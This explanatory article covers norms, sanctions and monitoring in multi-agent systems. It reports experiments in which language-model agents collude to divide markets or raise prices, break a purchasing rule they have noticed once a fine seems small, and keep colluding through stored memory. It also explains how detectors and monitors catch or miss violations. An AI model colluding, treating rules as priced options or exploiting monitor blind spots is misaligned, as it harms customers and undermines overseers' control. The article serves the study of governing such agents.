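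Some games have no stable law. If agent 1 wants to make the same choice as agent 2, but agent 2 wants to make a different one, then one of them will want to switch whatever pair of choices the law prescribes. Where stable laws exist, finding one is NP-complete, although it is easy to check for laws that prescribe a single choice for each agent. There is also an efficient method if one agent has far fewer strategies than the other. If one has 10 and the other has 1,024, for example, a computer can try all 1,023 ways of leaving the agent with 10 at least one strategy.

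### Designing the game

When no law is stable by itself, the regulator can change the payoffs. In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani start from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that lead self-interested players to a desired outcome. Like Grossi and colleagues, they treat norms and sanctions as changes to a game. In their game, the agents' joint actions move the system from one state to another.

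In the parking example, one rule defines parking without paying as a violation, and another imposes a €50 fine for it. A driver who parks without paying then ends up in a state that includes a fine. If drivers dislike fines, this changes which strategies are best responses and may change the equilibria. A sanction can also add or remove options. For instance, a driver whose car is towed can't drive home.

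The regulator then specifies which courses of events are acceptable, and the norms succeed if every equilibrium of the changed game leads to one of them. In the charging example, a fine of £120 fails because both robots breaking the rule is still an equilibrium, while a fine of £160 passes. The definition has a loophole, because norms also pass if the changed game has no equilibria to check, even though nobody can then say what the agents will do.

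*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with *strong implementation*, which requires that at least one equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium meets the objective. The £120 fine achieves only *weak implementation*, which requires just one equilibrium to meet the objective. The regulator in the paper pays subsidies from a limited budget instead of charging fines. Paying each robot £100 a night to keep the charging rule would make obedience an equilibrium, but it would cost the operator £200 every night. A fine that works costs the operator only the monitoring, because nobody has to pay it. However, subsidies also work on agents too poor to pay a fine.

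Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023) prove in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* that a tax on actions that depends on what has happened so far can achieve objectives that a fixed tax cannot. For example, a regulator could charge a robot for standing still only if it has made no delivery in the last 20 steps.

How hard it is to find suitable rules depends on what the regulator requires of them. Ågotnes and colleagues require the least. Their law is a set of forbidden steps, and each agent decides before the system starts whether to obey all of it or none. They call the law a *Nash implementation* if universal obedience is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by being the only violator. Checking a proposed law is quick because it takes one comparison per agent, or 100 comparisons for 100 agents. But deciding whether any such law exists is NP-complete, even with two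 agents. If there are 50 steps that the law might forbid, there are about 10¹⁵ possible laws.

Bulling and Dastani's test is harder because it covers every equilibrium. To check a set of norms, a computer must show that *for every* combination of strategies with an unacceptable outcome, *there is* an agent that could do better by changing its own strategy. To find such norms, it must also determine whether *there is* a set of norms for which all this holds. Problems with more alternations between "for every" and "there is" are higher in the *polynomial hierarchy*, and most computer scientists believe that each level is harder than the one below. NP is the first level, checking the norms belongs to the second and finding them to the third. *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016), a longer treatment of the theory, also places the complexity at the second and third levels.

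| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it an equilibrium for everyone to obey this law? (Ågotnes and colleagues) | Polynomial |
| Is there a law for which it is? (Ågotnes and colleagues) | NP-complete |
| Do these norms make every equilibrium acceptable? (Bulling and Dastani) | Π₂ᵖ-complete (second level) |
| Are there norms that do? (Bulling and Dastani) | Σ₃ᵖ-complete (third level) |
| Can subsidies within a budget achieve weak or strong implementation? (Gutierrez and colleagues) | PSPACE-complete |
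| Can taxes make some equilibrium meet the objective? (Hyland and colleagues) | 2EXPTIME-complete (doubly exponential time) |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models describe agents and objectives differently. Simpler objectives can make a problem easier. For example, Gutierrez and colleagues' weak problem is only NP-complete when the objective has a form such as "if the robots keep asking for the charger, each keeps getting it". For taxes, nobody yet knows how hard it is to make *every* equilibrium meet the objective, but Hyland and colleagues suspect it is harder still.

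### What the theory assumes

Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the regulator knows the whole game, including every agent's payoffs, which is seldom realistic in an open system. Bulling and Dastani require less knowledge, because their regulator lists the preferences the agents might have and looks for norms that work for each. But the list may omit the agents' actual preferences, and a longer list makes suitable norms harder to find.

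Knowing only the form of an agent's goals can sometimes help a regulator predict whether it will obey. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that a new law that everyone obeys can't endanger a goal such as never colliding, but it may harm an agent that wants to keep an option open, such as leaving by the north exit. The regulator should therefore expect more resistance from agents that want to keep their options open.

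Even a regulator that knows all the payoffs may not know which equilibrium the agents will reach. Hyland and colleagues give the example of two robots in an orchard whose only goal is never to crash into each other, and whose actions cost nothing. The robots could pick apples and carry them to the basket, as the regulator wants, or they could stand still forever. Both are equilibria, as are infinitely many other behaviours, and the taxes have to eliminate those in which no apples arrive. In the warehouse, with a fine of £120, the robots could settle on either keeping or breaking the rule, perhaps depending on what they did before the fine was introduced.

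The theory also assumes that agents can work out their best responses. These games are hard for the regulator to analyse, so real agents may well fail to find the equilibrium. Learning can partly replace calculation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error. Without intervention, the programs reliably learned to collude. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose, and came close to zero for large penalties. But a program that learns this way has to commit violations before it learns to avoid them, so this kind of learning is no use where a single violation does irreparable harm.

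Finally, the sanction has to matter to the agent. Hyland and colleagues model agents that put their goal first and consider costs only when choosing between ways of achieving it. No tax, however high, will make such an agent give up its goal. If a robot's goal is to deliver by noon, and it can do so only by overstaying at the charger, it will overstay whatever the tax. To prevent this, the operator has to cut the power after ten minutes or persuade the owner to change the goal.

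Idowu and colleagues list sanctions that could affect a program: lowering its score or reward, removing capabilities such as shared memory or access to a tool, and excluding it from some or all transactions. They also warn that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, and so escape its bad record. This limits *S*. If a suspended robot can return under a new name for £50, a suspension costs its owner at most £50. With a 25% chance of a sanction, that deters only violations worth £12.50 or less. The operator could sanction the owner instead of the robot, or make re-entry expensive. However, higher sanctions may also discourage legitimate cooperation among agents that fear being mistaken for colluders.

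### Obeying for other reasons

Not every agent decides by comparing payoffs. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, survey designs for agents that reason about norms. Faced with the charging rule, these agents would reach their decisions quite differently:

- An agent built on the BOID design has a fixed order of priority among its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. A "socially responsible" one puts obligations before desires and unplugs even if there is no fine, while a "selfish" one stays.
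- A NoA agent, in the original version of that design, removes every action that violates a norm it has adopted before it chooses, so it never considers staying.
- A Nu-BDI agent ranks its plans by how far they violate norms and picks the one that violates them least. It may overstay if every available plan breaks some rule.
- An agent designed by Fagundes and colleagues does apply something like the deterrence condition. It compares the expected payoffs of obeying and violating, taking into account the cost of a violation and the chance of detection.

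If all the robots were socially responsible in this sense, the operator wouldn't need fines. But an agent with a fixed priority for obligations has little norm autonomy, and in an open system each owner can earn more from a selfish robot while the others obey.

Agents built on language models have no such explicit order of priority, so researchers have to find out by experiment why they comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) took three theories of why people obey rules and tested them on twelve models. Deterrence theory, which they trace to the economist Gary Becker, says that people obey when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Legitimacy theory says that people obey because they accept the authority behind a rule. Expressive theory says that a law works by signalling what others consider acceptable.

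Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant, instructed to watch costs, and had to choose a toner supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. When the instructions said state regulation required a certified supplier but mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The other two complied in 96% and 83% of trials.

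Okamoto and colleagues then added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Even if the fine had been certain, it would only have equalled the saving, so a calculating agent should break the rule. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash still complied every time, as the legitimacy theory predicts. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%. With 25 trials per condition, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, so these falls are too large to be chance. When the instructions described a likely audit and a larger fine, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

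The paper compares this to a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after a small fine was introduced, apparently because they came to see lateness as something they could pay for rather than a failure of duty. The experiment on models doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. A model given no information about enforcement may assume that breaking the law is risky, and then learn from the added sentence that it isn't. The model would then have been calculating all along, and the new information would have lowered its estimate of *pS*.

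Under a neutrally worded, weakly enforced rule, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% of trials to 92% when the model was told that another company had been fined. This result also fits more than one theory, because the news could have raised the model's estimate of the risk of being fined or signalled that people take the rule seriously.

For some models, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the instructions. A company can do this with its own purchasing agent, but the operator of an open warehouse can't, because the firms write their robots' instructions and will want to know what a violation costs. If the operator publishes a fine, it should be large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition. A smaller fine may not deter agents that calculate whether to comply, and it may also lead some agents to disobey that would have complied if no fine had been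 published.

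## Do sanctions change what language-model agents do?

Okamoto and colleagues tested one purchasing agent at a time, so agents could not profit by breaking a rule together. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions in a simulated market where two language models each ran a firm and could profit by colluding. The models operated under no rules, a written ban on collusion, or a public system of rules with fines and suspensions.

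### How two firms divide a market

The market is a *Cournot game*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. (In Anthropic's pricing game, firms chose prices instead.) There are two goods, A and B. The price of each, in dollars, is

*P* = 100 − *Q*/2

where *Q* is the total quantity of that good. Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each can make up to 100 units a round.

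In the only equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of the good it produces cheaply and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of the good it produces cheaply and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800, while customers get fewer goods.

A firm that broke this arrangement by making 20 units of its rival's good would earn an extra $200 that round and cost the rival $600. But the rival can respond in later rounds, so two firms that compete repeatedly may learn to stay out of each other's market without communicating.

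*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) found that language models divided markets between them without communicating. Firms run by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 played for 50 rounds with instructions to maximise profit. They could see past quantities, prices and profits, and they kept notes for themselves from round to round. In all ten reported runs where each firm could produce a different good more cheaply, each took over nearly the whole market for that good. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

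### Measuring the division

The experiment measures *concentration* with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good. With two firms, the index ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. *Specialisation* is the standard deviation of a firm's quantities of the two goods, divided by their mean. It is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both and 1 for a firm that makes only one.

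Firms with different costs specialise a little even when they compete. The researchers therefore calculate how far each measure exceeds its competitive level and convert the result into a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). A run is in tier 4 if, for example, specialisation is more than 150% above the competitive level.

These measures describe who makes what and ignore the price, which can be misleading. Here are four cases, worked out from the formulas, in which both firms follow the same pattern:

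| Units of cheap good and other good per firm | Price | Profit per firm | HHI | Specialisation | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competition) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (complete division) | $70.00 | $1,800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues' firms often settled near the third case. It counts as severe collusion, although the firms produce so much that customers pay less than under competition. In the fourth case, the firms hold back output evenly and charge as much as under complete division, but the score shows no collusion. A lower tier therefore means the firms divided the market less, which may or may not have helped customers.

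*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) adds that outcomes alone can't reveal whether agents are colluding, because collusion depends on how they would react to one another. In the Cournot market, a researcher could force one firm to enter the other's market and see whether the other firm retaliates.

### The governance graph

The sanctions put into practice a proposal called *Institutional AI*. In a companion paper, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training and written instructions can't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may learn goals its developers didn't intend or treat its instructions as non-binding when they get in the way. Even agents that behave well alone may come to collude. Institutional AI therefore changes the incentives around the agents and leaves the models as they are.

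Its main tool is a *governance graph*, a public diagram of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. In the Cournot experiment, a firm's standing gets worse in this order:

- **Active:** the firm is in good standing.
- **Warning:** the firm receives a public notice but pays nothing.
- **Fined:** the firm loses 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
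- **Suspended:** the firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to Active by keeping its record clean, or it can earn a credit after two clean rounds and use it to reduce its fine by one level. A firm that uses a credit passes through a short-lived fifth state, Credited. A fined firm can't get relief while concentration is above 0.65.

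Two programs apply the rules each round:

1. The detector, called the Oracle, checks the public record of the market for four signs: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, high concentration, and high specialisation. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
2. If the evidence crosses a threshold, the detector opens a case, and the published policy selects a move on the graph.
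3. The controller checks that the graph permits the move, applies the sanction, and records it in a log that allows additions but no changes.
4. Each firm's next instructions include a notice of its own standing, the other firm's standing, and how to recover.

The graph, the fines and the policy are in one public file with a digital fingerprint, so an auditor can trace any sanction to the exact version of the rules that produced it. In this system the firms can still break the rule against dividing the market, whereas electronic institutions mainly block messages.

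### What happened in the markets

Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each pair of models. The columns below show how the runs were distributed:

| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean tier** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Tier 1 (mild)** | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| **Tier 2 (moderate)** | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| **Tier 3 (strong)** | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| **Tier 4 (severe)** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

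The number of severe runs fell from 45 to 40 with the written ban, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and to five with sanctions. No run in any condition reached tier 0.

The mean tier fell under sanctions for every pair of models:

| Models | Mean tier without rules | Change with written ban | Change with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
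| Two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |

If sanctions made no difference, all six pairs would move in the same direction only once in 32 experiments. The written ban seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast, but two GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more when told not to.

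The researchers first tried several versions of the sanctions to find one that reduced severe collusion. They then fixed the rules and collected new runs, so they didn't just pick the luckiest results. But the rules were tuned to this market, and the same fines and thresholds might do worse in another.

It is less clear how much harm there was to prevent, because the length of the runs is uncertain. Two competing firms would together earn about $2,889 a round. Without rules, the pairs earned an average of $79,829 per run, as much as they would earn in 27.6 rounds of competition. One of the published notices dates from round 25, so at least some runs lasted that long. If every run had 25 rounds, the firms earned 11% more than in competition, while complete division would have earned them 25% more. If the runs had 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the firms earned 45% less than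 in competition. Profits fell to $66,815 under sanctions, but fines may account for part of the drop.

### Deterred or corrected?

In the 90 runs with sanctions, the controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It acted in 81 of those runs, and the first sanction in these took effect around round 5 on average. The threat of sanctions alone was therefore not usually enough to deter the firms. Most pairs seem to have started dividing the market, then changed their behaviour after the controller responded.

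The other nine runs don't show much deterrence either. Even without rules, ten of the 90 runs had only mild collusion, so about that many pairs might have avoided sanctions anyway. A better test would compare the first few rounds, before the controller has punished anyone, with and without the sanctions in force.

The fines were large enough to deter a calculating firm. Complete division gains each firm $356 a round, and even the lowest fine would take $630 of its $1,800 profit, so the deterrence condition holds if the firm expects a fine in at least 57% of the rounds in which it colludes. But because the fine takes a share of all profit, it doesn't change which quantities earn the most in the round when the firm pays it. The fine gives the firm a reason to change only if the firm understands that its output now will affect its standing later.

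### Was it the money or the message?

The notices explained this. They also advised firms to "diversify across commodities", which reduces specialisation, one of the two measures that determine the tier. The detector tracked the same two measures, so a firm that followed the advice would have scored better even if it didn't care about fines.

The written ban also included an instruction not to specialise and a warning that somebody might be monitoring the firms. But its text was the same every round, whereas the notices contained updates on each firm's standing and progress. The sanctions condition therefore added both fines and feedback, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Separating them would take two more conditions, one with only the notices and one with only the fines.

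Nobody appears to have repeated the Cournot experiment, but Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested fines without notices in a pricing game. Two agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. The regulator subtracted a penalty of φ*X* from each firm's profit, and the agents saw only the reduced profit. Here φ is the chance of detection, which rises when prices stay high, and *X* is the firm's accumulated overcharging, which fades over time.

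Garra measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. When the agents' instructions stressed protecting profitability, their prices averaged 0.57 without regulation, 0.24 with a written warning that a regulator was watching, and 0.08 with the hidden penalty. The agents' notes gave no clear sign that they had guessed a regulator existed. This suggests penalties can work without explanation, at least in this game, although three of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there was only one model and few runs.

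Another pricing experiment seems to contradict this. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acting as a "Warden" fined two firms run by a small DeepSeek model. The firms' *profit gain*, which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly, fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. With three firms, it rose from 0.15 to 0.31, though the margins of error overlap.

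But the Warden was told to fine the firms as little as possible, and with two firms it took only about 4% of their profit. Charging the monopoly price earns firms 51% more than competing does, so a calculating firm would accept such a fine. Garra's penalties also averaged less than 5% of profit by the end, but only because prices had already come down. If the firms had kept charging the monopoly price, the penalty would have grown to about 48% of their profit and left them worse off than under competition. Deterrence depends on how much more a firm will pay if it colludes, which the average fine doesn't measure.

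### When is a written ban enough?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably restrain agents that are trying to maximise something. Their results support this for three models in one market, but other models have obeyed such prohibitions. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, firms run by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a profit gain of 0.20 when told only to maximise profit. When they were also told to avoid collusion, the gain fell to zero and prices were almost exactly at the competitive level.

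Under the same ban, the small DeepSeek model's average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, well above the competitive price of $1.47, while its profits fell. The ban made both customers and firms worse off, apparently because the model became worse at choosing prices.

The effect of a ban can also depend on the game. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion in a pricing game, but the ban seems to have made it collude more in the Cournot market. One possible reason is that a ban is easier to follow when firms set prices, because a firm can comply by charging less. In the Cournot market, a competitive firm should specialise to some extent, and the ban didn't specify how much specialisation was allowed.

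When a model breaks a written rule, it has often noticed the rule. Okamoto and colleagues found that their purchasing agents mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. Making a rule more prominent may therefore achieve little if the agent has read it and decided that saving money matters more.

An agent's other instructions can have as much influence as the ban. Garra compared two wordings of the instruction to maximise profit, both from earlier work by Sara Fish and colleagues. The wording that stressed profitability produced the score of 0.57. The other encouraged experiments and included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With no regulator, it produced a score of −0.17, which means prices were slightly below the competitive level. In an open system, though, each firm writes its own agent's instructions and can choose the more profitable wording.

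### More firms and long memories

The Cournot experiment may exaggerate how much collusion a regulator would face in a larger market, because it had only two firms, which can easily keep track of each other. Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in their pricing game, all run by DeepSeek models told to value long-term profit. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% above with three, but only 11% above with four and 3% with five. Collusion also weakened when one seller cared only about short-term profit or had less data about its competitor.

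A regulator might therefore do better to bring in competitors than to fine the existing firms. Garra added a third seller that chose its price at random from a narrow range around the old competitive price. The two language-model firms then cut their prices below the new competitive level in every run. Adding a competitor leaves all the firms free to set their own prices, but somebody has to supply a real one. Prices below the competitive level may also be too low for a healthy market.

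Larger markets might also make sanctions harder to apply, because the detector would have to decide which of several firms had coordinated. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list tests with three or more firms, and with firms that can communicate, as future work.

It is also not known whether the Cournot firms would go back to dividing the market if the sanctions stopped. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied agents that check each other's work and had begun to waive a rule. They kept colluding after the incentive to do so was gone. Replacing one of the agents ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent behaved as before because the habit was stored in its memory. The Cournot firms also keep notes between rounds, so a suspended firm could return with its old strategy. Idowu and colleagues list sanctions on capabilities, such as cutting off shared memory or limiting how far ahead an agent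 plans, which might work better against such habits.

All these penalties came from outside the group of firms. Punishment between agents may not have the same effect. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), it slightly lowered contributions to the group.

### How much freedom did the firms keep?

The controller never rewrote a firm's production plan to make it less collusive, and no human approved the firm's decisions. A firm could read the notice, divide the market anyway and pay the fine, so it kept its norm autonomy. But a firm on the highest fine loses its entire profit for the round, so its freedom to keep breaking the rule is worth very little.

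Suspension is different because it forces a firm's output to zero whatever the firm decides. There were only 12 suspensions, and the controller refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. If each suspension lasted five rounds and each run lasted at least 25, firms were suspended for at most 1.3% of their turns.

The rules also left firms some room to specialise for legitimate reasons, such as a lower cost of making one good. In competition, the lower-cost producer has about 64% of the market for its good. At the concentration limit of 0.65, it has about 77% and can still qualify for relief from a fine.

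## How can a regulator tell that a rule is broken or is failing?

A regulator has to find out both whether agents are breaking a rule and whether following it still serves the system objective. In the Cournot markets, the detector could read every firm's output from a public record, but most regulators see much less of what agents do. Even a complete record of violations wouldn't show whether a rule works. The firms in those markets could have complied with the rule and stopped specialising while customers went on paying too much.

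### What a monitor can prove

Suppose the warehouse operator enforces its limit of 2 metres per second in a 40-metre aisle but has cameras only at the two ends. A robot that keeps to the limit needs at least 20 seconds to travel the aisle. If a robot takes 15 seconds, it averaged about 2.7 metres per second and must have broken the limit somewhere between the cameras. If it takes 25 seconds, the operator can't tell whether it kept to the limit, because it may have driven steadily or gone over the limit for half the aisle and then waited.

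Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, make this reasoning precise. They call a complete course of events a *run*. Let *R* be the set of all possible runs and *N* the set of lawful ones. A monitor is then a function *m* that maps each run *r* to *m*(*r*), the set of runs that might have happened as far as the monitor can tell. There are three possible verdicts:

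- **Violation:** no run in *m*(*r*) is lawful.
- **Compliance:** every run in *m*(*r*) is lawful.
- **Undecided:** *m*(*r*) contains both lawful and unlawful runs.

A monitor is *correct* if *m*(*r*) always includes *r*. A correct monitor never reports a violation that didn't happen, because it reports one only when every run in *m*(*r*) is unlawful, and the actual run is among them. It may still miss violations, as the cameras do when the robot takes 25 seconds. A noisy camera, which can register events that never happened, isn't correct.

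A second monitor narrows the possible runs to those that fit both sets of observations. With a camera halfway along the aisle, the operator can catch a robot that covers the first 20 metres in 8 seconds and the rest in 17.

Monitors that prove nothing separately can even prove every violation together. In one of Bulling and colleagues' examples, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two may not be on the stretch at once. Three monitors each check one condition at the moment when the left car drives in:

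- The right car is waiting and keeps waiting.
- The right car is already on the stretch and stays there.
- The right car drives in at the same moment.

Each monitor outputs "yes" if its condition holds or if the left car never drives in. A "yes" from the first monitor could therefore mean that the left car broke the rule or that it never drove in. The regulator can tell these cases apart by checking all three outputs. Three yeses mean that the left car never drove in, three noes mean that it entered lawfully, and exactly one yes means that it broke the rule.

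Checking whether a set of monitors is good enough for a norm is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking whether a system of this kind can break the norm.

A regulator can also learn more from the monitors it has by working out what the agents must have done out of sight. Criado and Such's *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* gives an example in which three robots move between six offices. No robot may enter an office that another one occupies, and cameras cover only some of the corridors.

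In the first step, the cameras show only robot 1, driving from A to B. In the second, they show robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have driven from E to A in the first step, when robot 1 was still in A, so it broke the rule. Robot 2 also broke the rule, because robots always move in this example and the only corridors from D lead to A and E, which were both occupied. The monitor can tell this without knowing which office robot 2 entered.

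An exhaustive search for what the unseen robots did soon becomes too slow. Ten unseen robots with four possible moves each could have acted in over a million combinations. Criado and Such also offer an approximate method that considers each robot separately, which means 40 moves per pass, but it can miss violations that the full search would find. In their simulations, with randomly placed corridors and cameras, reconstructing unseen actions noticeably increased the number of violations detected.

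Robot 2 had no lawful move, so its violation is weak evidence that the robot itself is at fault. Criado and Such point out that such violations can reveal a badly designed norm, though an agent may also have manoeuvred itself into a position where it could only break the rule. An operator who fines robot 2 without checking how it got there may be punishing it for the designer's mistake.

Cameras also cost money to install and run. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado drops the usual assumption that monitoring is free and describes a monitor that selects which of its resources to deploy.

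### Replacing a rule with one that can be checked

If better monitoring is too expensive, the regulator can change the norm to fit the monitor. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, show how to do this without punishing anyone unfairly. In their example, cars on a ring road may drive at 60, 70 or 80 miles per hour, and the limit is 60. The only speed camera can detect whether a car is doing more than 70, but can't distinguish 60 from 70. The best norm it can check is therefore a limit of 70. Every car it catches has broken the original limit, but cars doing 70 are not caught.

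The method applies to norms with three parts: a condition that brings the norm into force, an action it forbids or requires, and a deadline that ends it. Suppose that a robot carrying glass may not exceed 2 metres per second until it has unloaded. The operator can recognise glass only in labelled crates, can detect only speeds above 3 metres per second, and can see a robot enter the unloading bay but not what it does there. The approximate norm changes each part in the agent's favour:

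1. It comes into force only when the robot picks up a labelled crate, because only then is the operator sure that the load is glass.
2. It forbids only speeds above 3 metres per second.
3. It ends when the robot enters the bay, because the robot may have unloaded from then on.

When a norm requires an action, the regulator has to accept anything that might fulfil it. Alechina and colleagues mention a university rule that lecturers must return feedback by a deadline. A program can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text.

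They prove that the resulting norm misses as few violations as possible for a norm that the monitor can fully check and that never punishes a lawful act. Computing it can take exponential time, since 20 yes-or-no observations can combine in over a million ways, but a person can often find the norm by inspection, as with the speed camera.

The approximation protects agents at the expense of the objective. A regulator could err in the other direction and forbid whatever the monitor can't distinguish from a violation. But the only such rule that would catch every car doing 70 also forbids driving at 60, which closes the road. When monitoring is poor, the regulator must choose between tolerating some violations and taking away lawful options.

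The regulator must also decide what to tell the agents. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But once drivers know that nobody can detect a speed of 70, those who obey only to avoid fines will drive at 70. If that speed is unsafe, the regulator needs a camera that can detect it.

### When most alarms are false

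Many real monitors flag actions that look suspicious, without proof of a violation, so some of the actions they flag are lawful. How often a flagged action is lawful depends on both the monitor's accuracy and how rare violations are.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 actions are violations, and that the monitor catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of lawful actions. It then flags 9 of the 10 violations and about 49 of the 990 lawful actions. Only 9 of the roughly 58 flagged actions are violations, or about 15%. In general, if π is the share of actions that are violations, *t* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of lawful actions flagged, the chance that a flagged action is a violation is

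π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

The chance that a flagged action is a violation falls as agents break the rule less often. If the rule works so well that only 1 action in 1,000 breaks it, fewer than 2% of flagged actions are violations, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

A sanction can still deter under these conditions. Breaking the rule raises an agent's chance of a fine from 5% to 90%, so a fine of £118 outweighs a gain of £100. But law-abiding agents bear most of the cost. A robot that makes 20 trips a night and never breaks the rule receives one fine a night on average, which would take more than half of the £200 it might earn. Its owner may well withdraw it. Robots may also avoid lawful actions that could be mistaken for violations. If the camera often misreads 1.9 metres per second as 2.1, careful robots will drive at 1.7.

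The regulator can limit this cost by making the response *graduated*, so that a first alarm leads to something mild and easy to reverse, such as a second check. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms about 8 of the 9 real violations and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms. The share of violations caught drops from 90% to 81%, so the fine must rise slightly, to £124. But the law-abiding robot's expected loss falls from £118 a night to about £6.

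The second check must have different sources of error from the first. If a reflective strip on a robot's side makes the camera give a wrong reading, a second reading from the same camera will be wrong too. The time the robot took to cross the aisle would be better evidence.

Another graduated scheme sends a notice after each of the first two alarms in a night and imposes a fine only at the third. A law-abiding robot with 20 trips is fined on about 7.5% of nights, while one that speeds on half its trips is fined on nearly every night. But a robot that speeds only once a night is fined on about 23% of nights, so occasional violations usually don't lead to a fine. That may be acceptable for speeding in an empty aisle, but not for deleting a database.

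Where a single violation would be disastrous, the monitor has to warn of it before it happens. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues learn a statistical model of a system's behaviour so that a monitor can predict possible safety violations. Fining an agent because of a prediction would be unfair, since it hasn't yet done anything wrong, but slowing it down for a few seconds does little harm if the prediction is mistaken.

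### Is the rule itself the problem?

Once the regulator knows how often agents obey, it can compare this with how often the system meets its objective. The comparison suggests where to look for a fault:

| | Objective met | Objective missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm mostly obeyed** | Nothing needs changing | The norm may be the wrong one |
| **Norm mostly broken** | The norm may be unnecessary | The sanction may be too weak |

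These are only first guesses. If agents break a rule and the system fails, for example, a heavier sanction will help only if obeying the rule would have made success more likely. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) starts from the same four cases but uses data from the running system to estimate what each norm contributes. It uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which variables may influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The variables are the context (such as time of day and weather), the state of each norm (obeyed, broken or switched off) and whether each objective is met.

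The program that revises the norms works in a loop:

1. It records what happens under the current norms until new data barely change the estimated probabilities.
2. If the objectives are met often enough, it leaves the norms alone. Otherwise, it finds the context in which failure is most likely.
3. If success there is more likely with a norm switched off, it removes or relaxes the norm.
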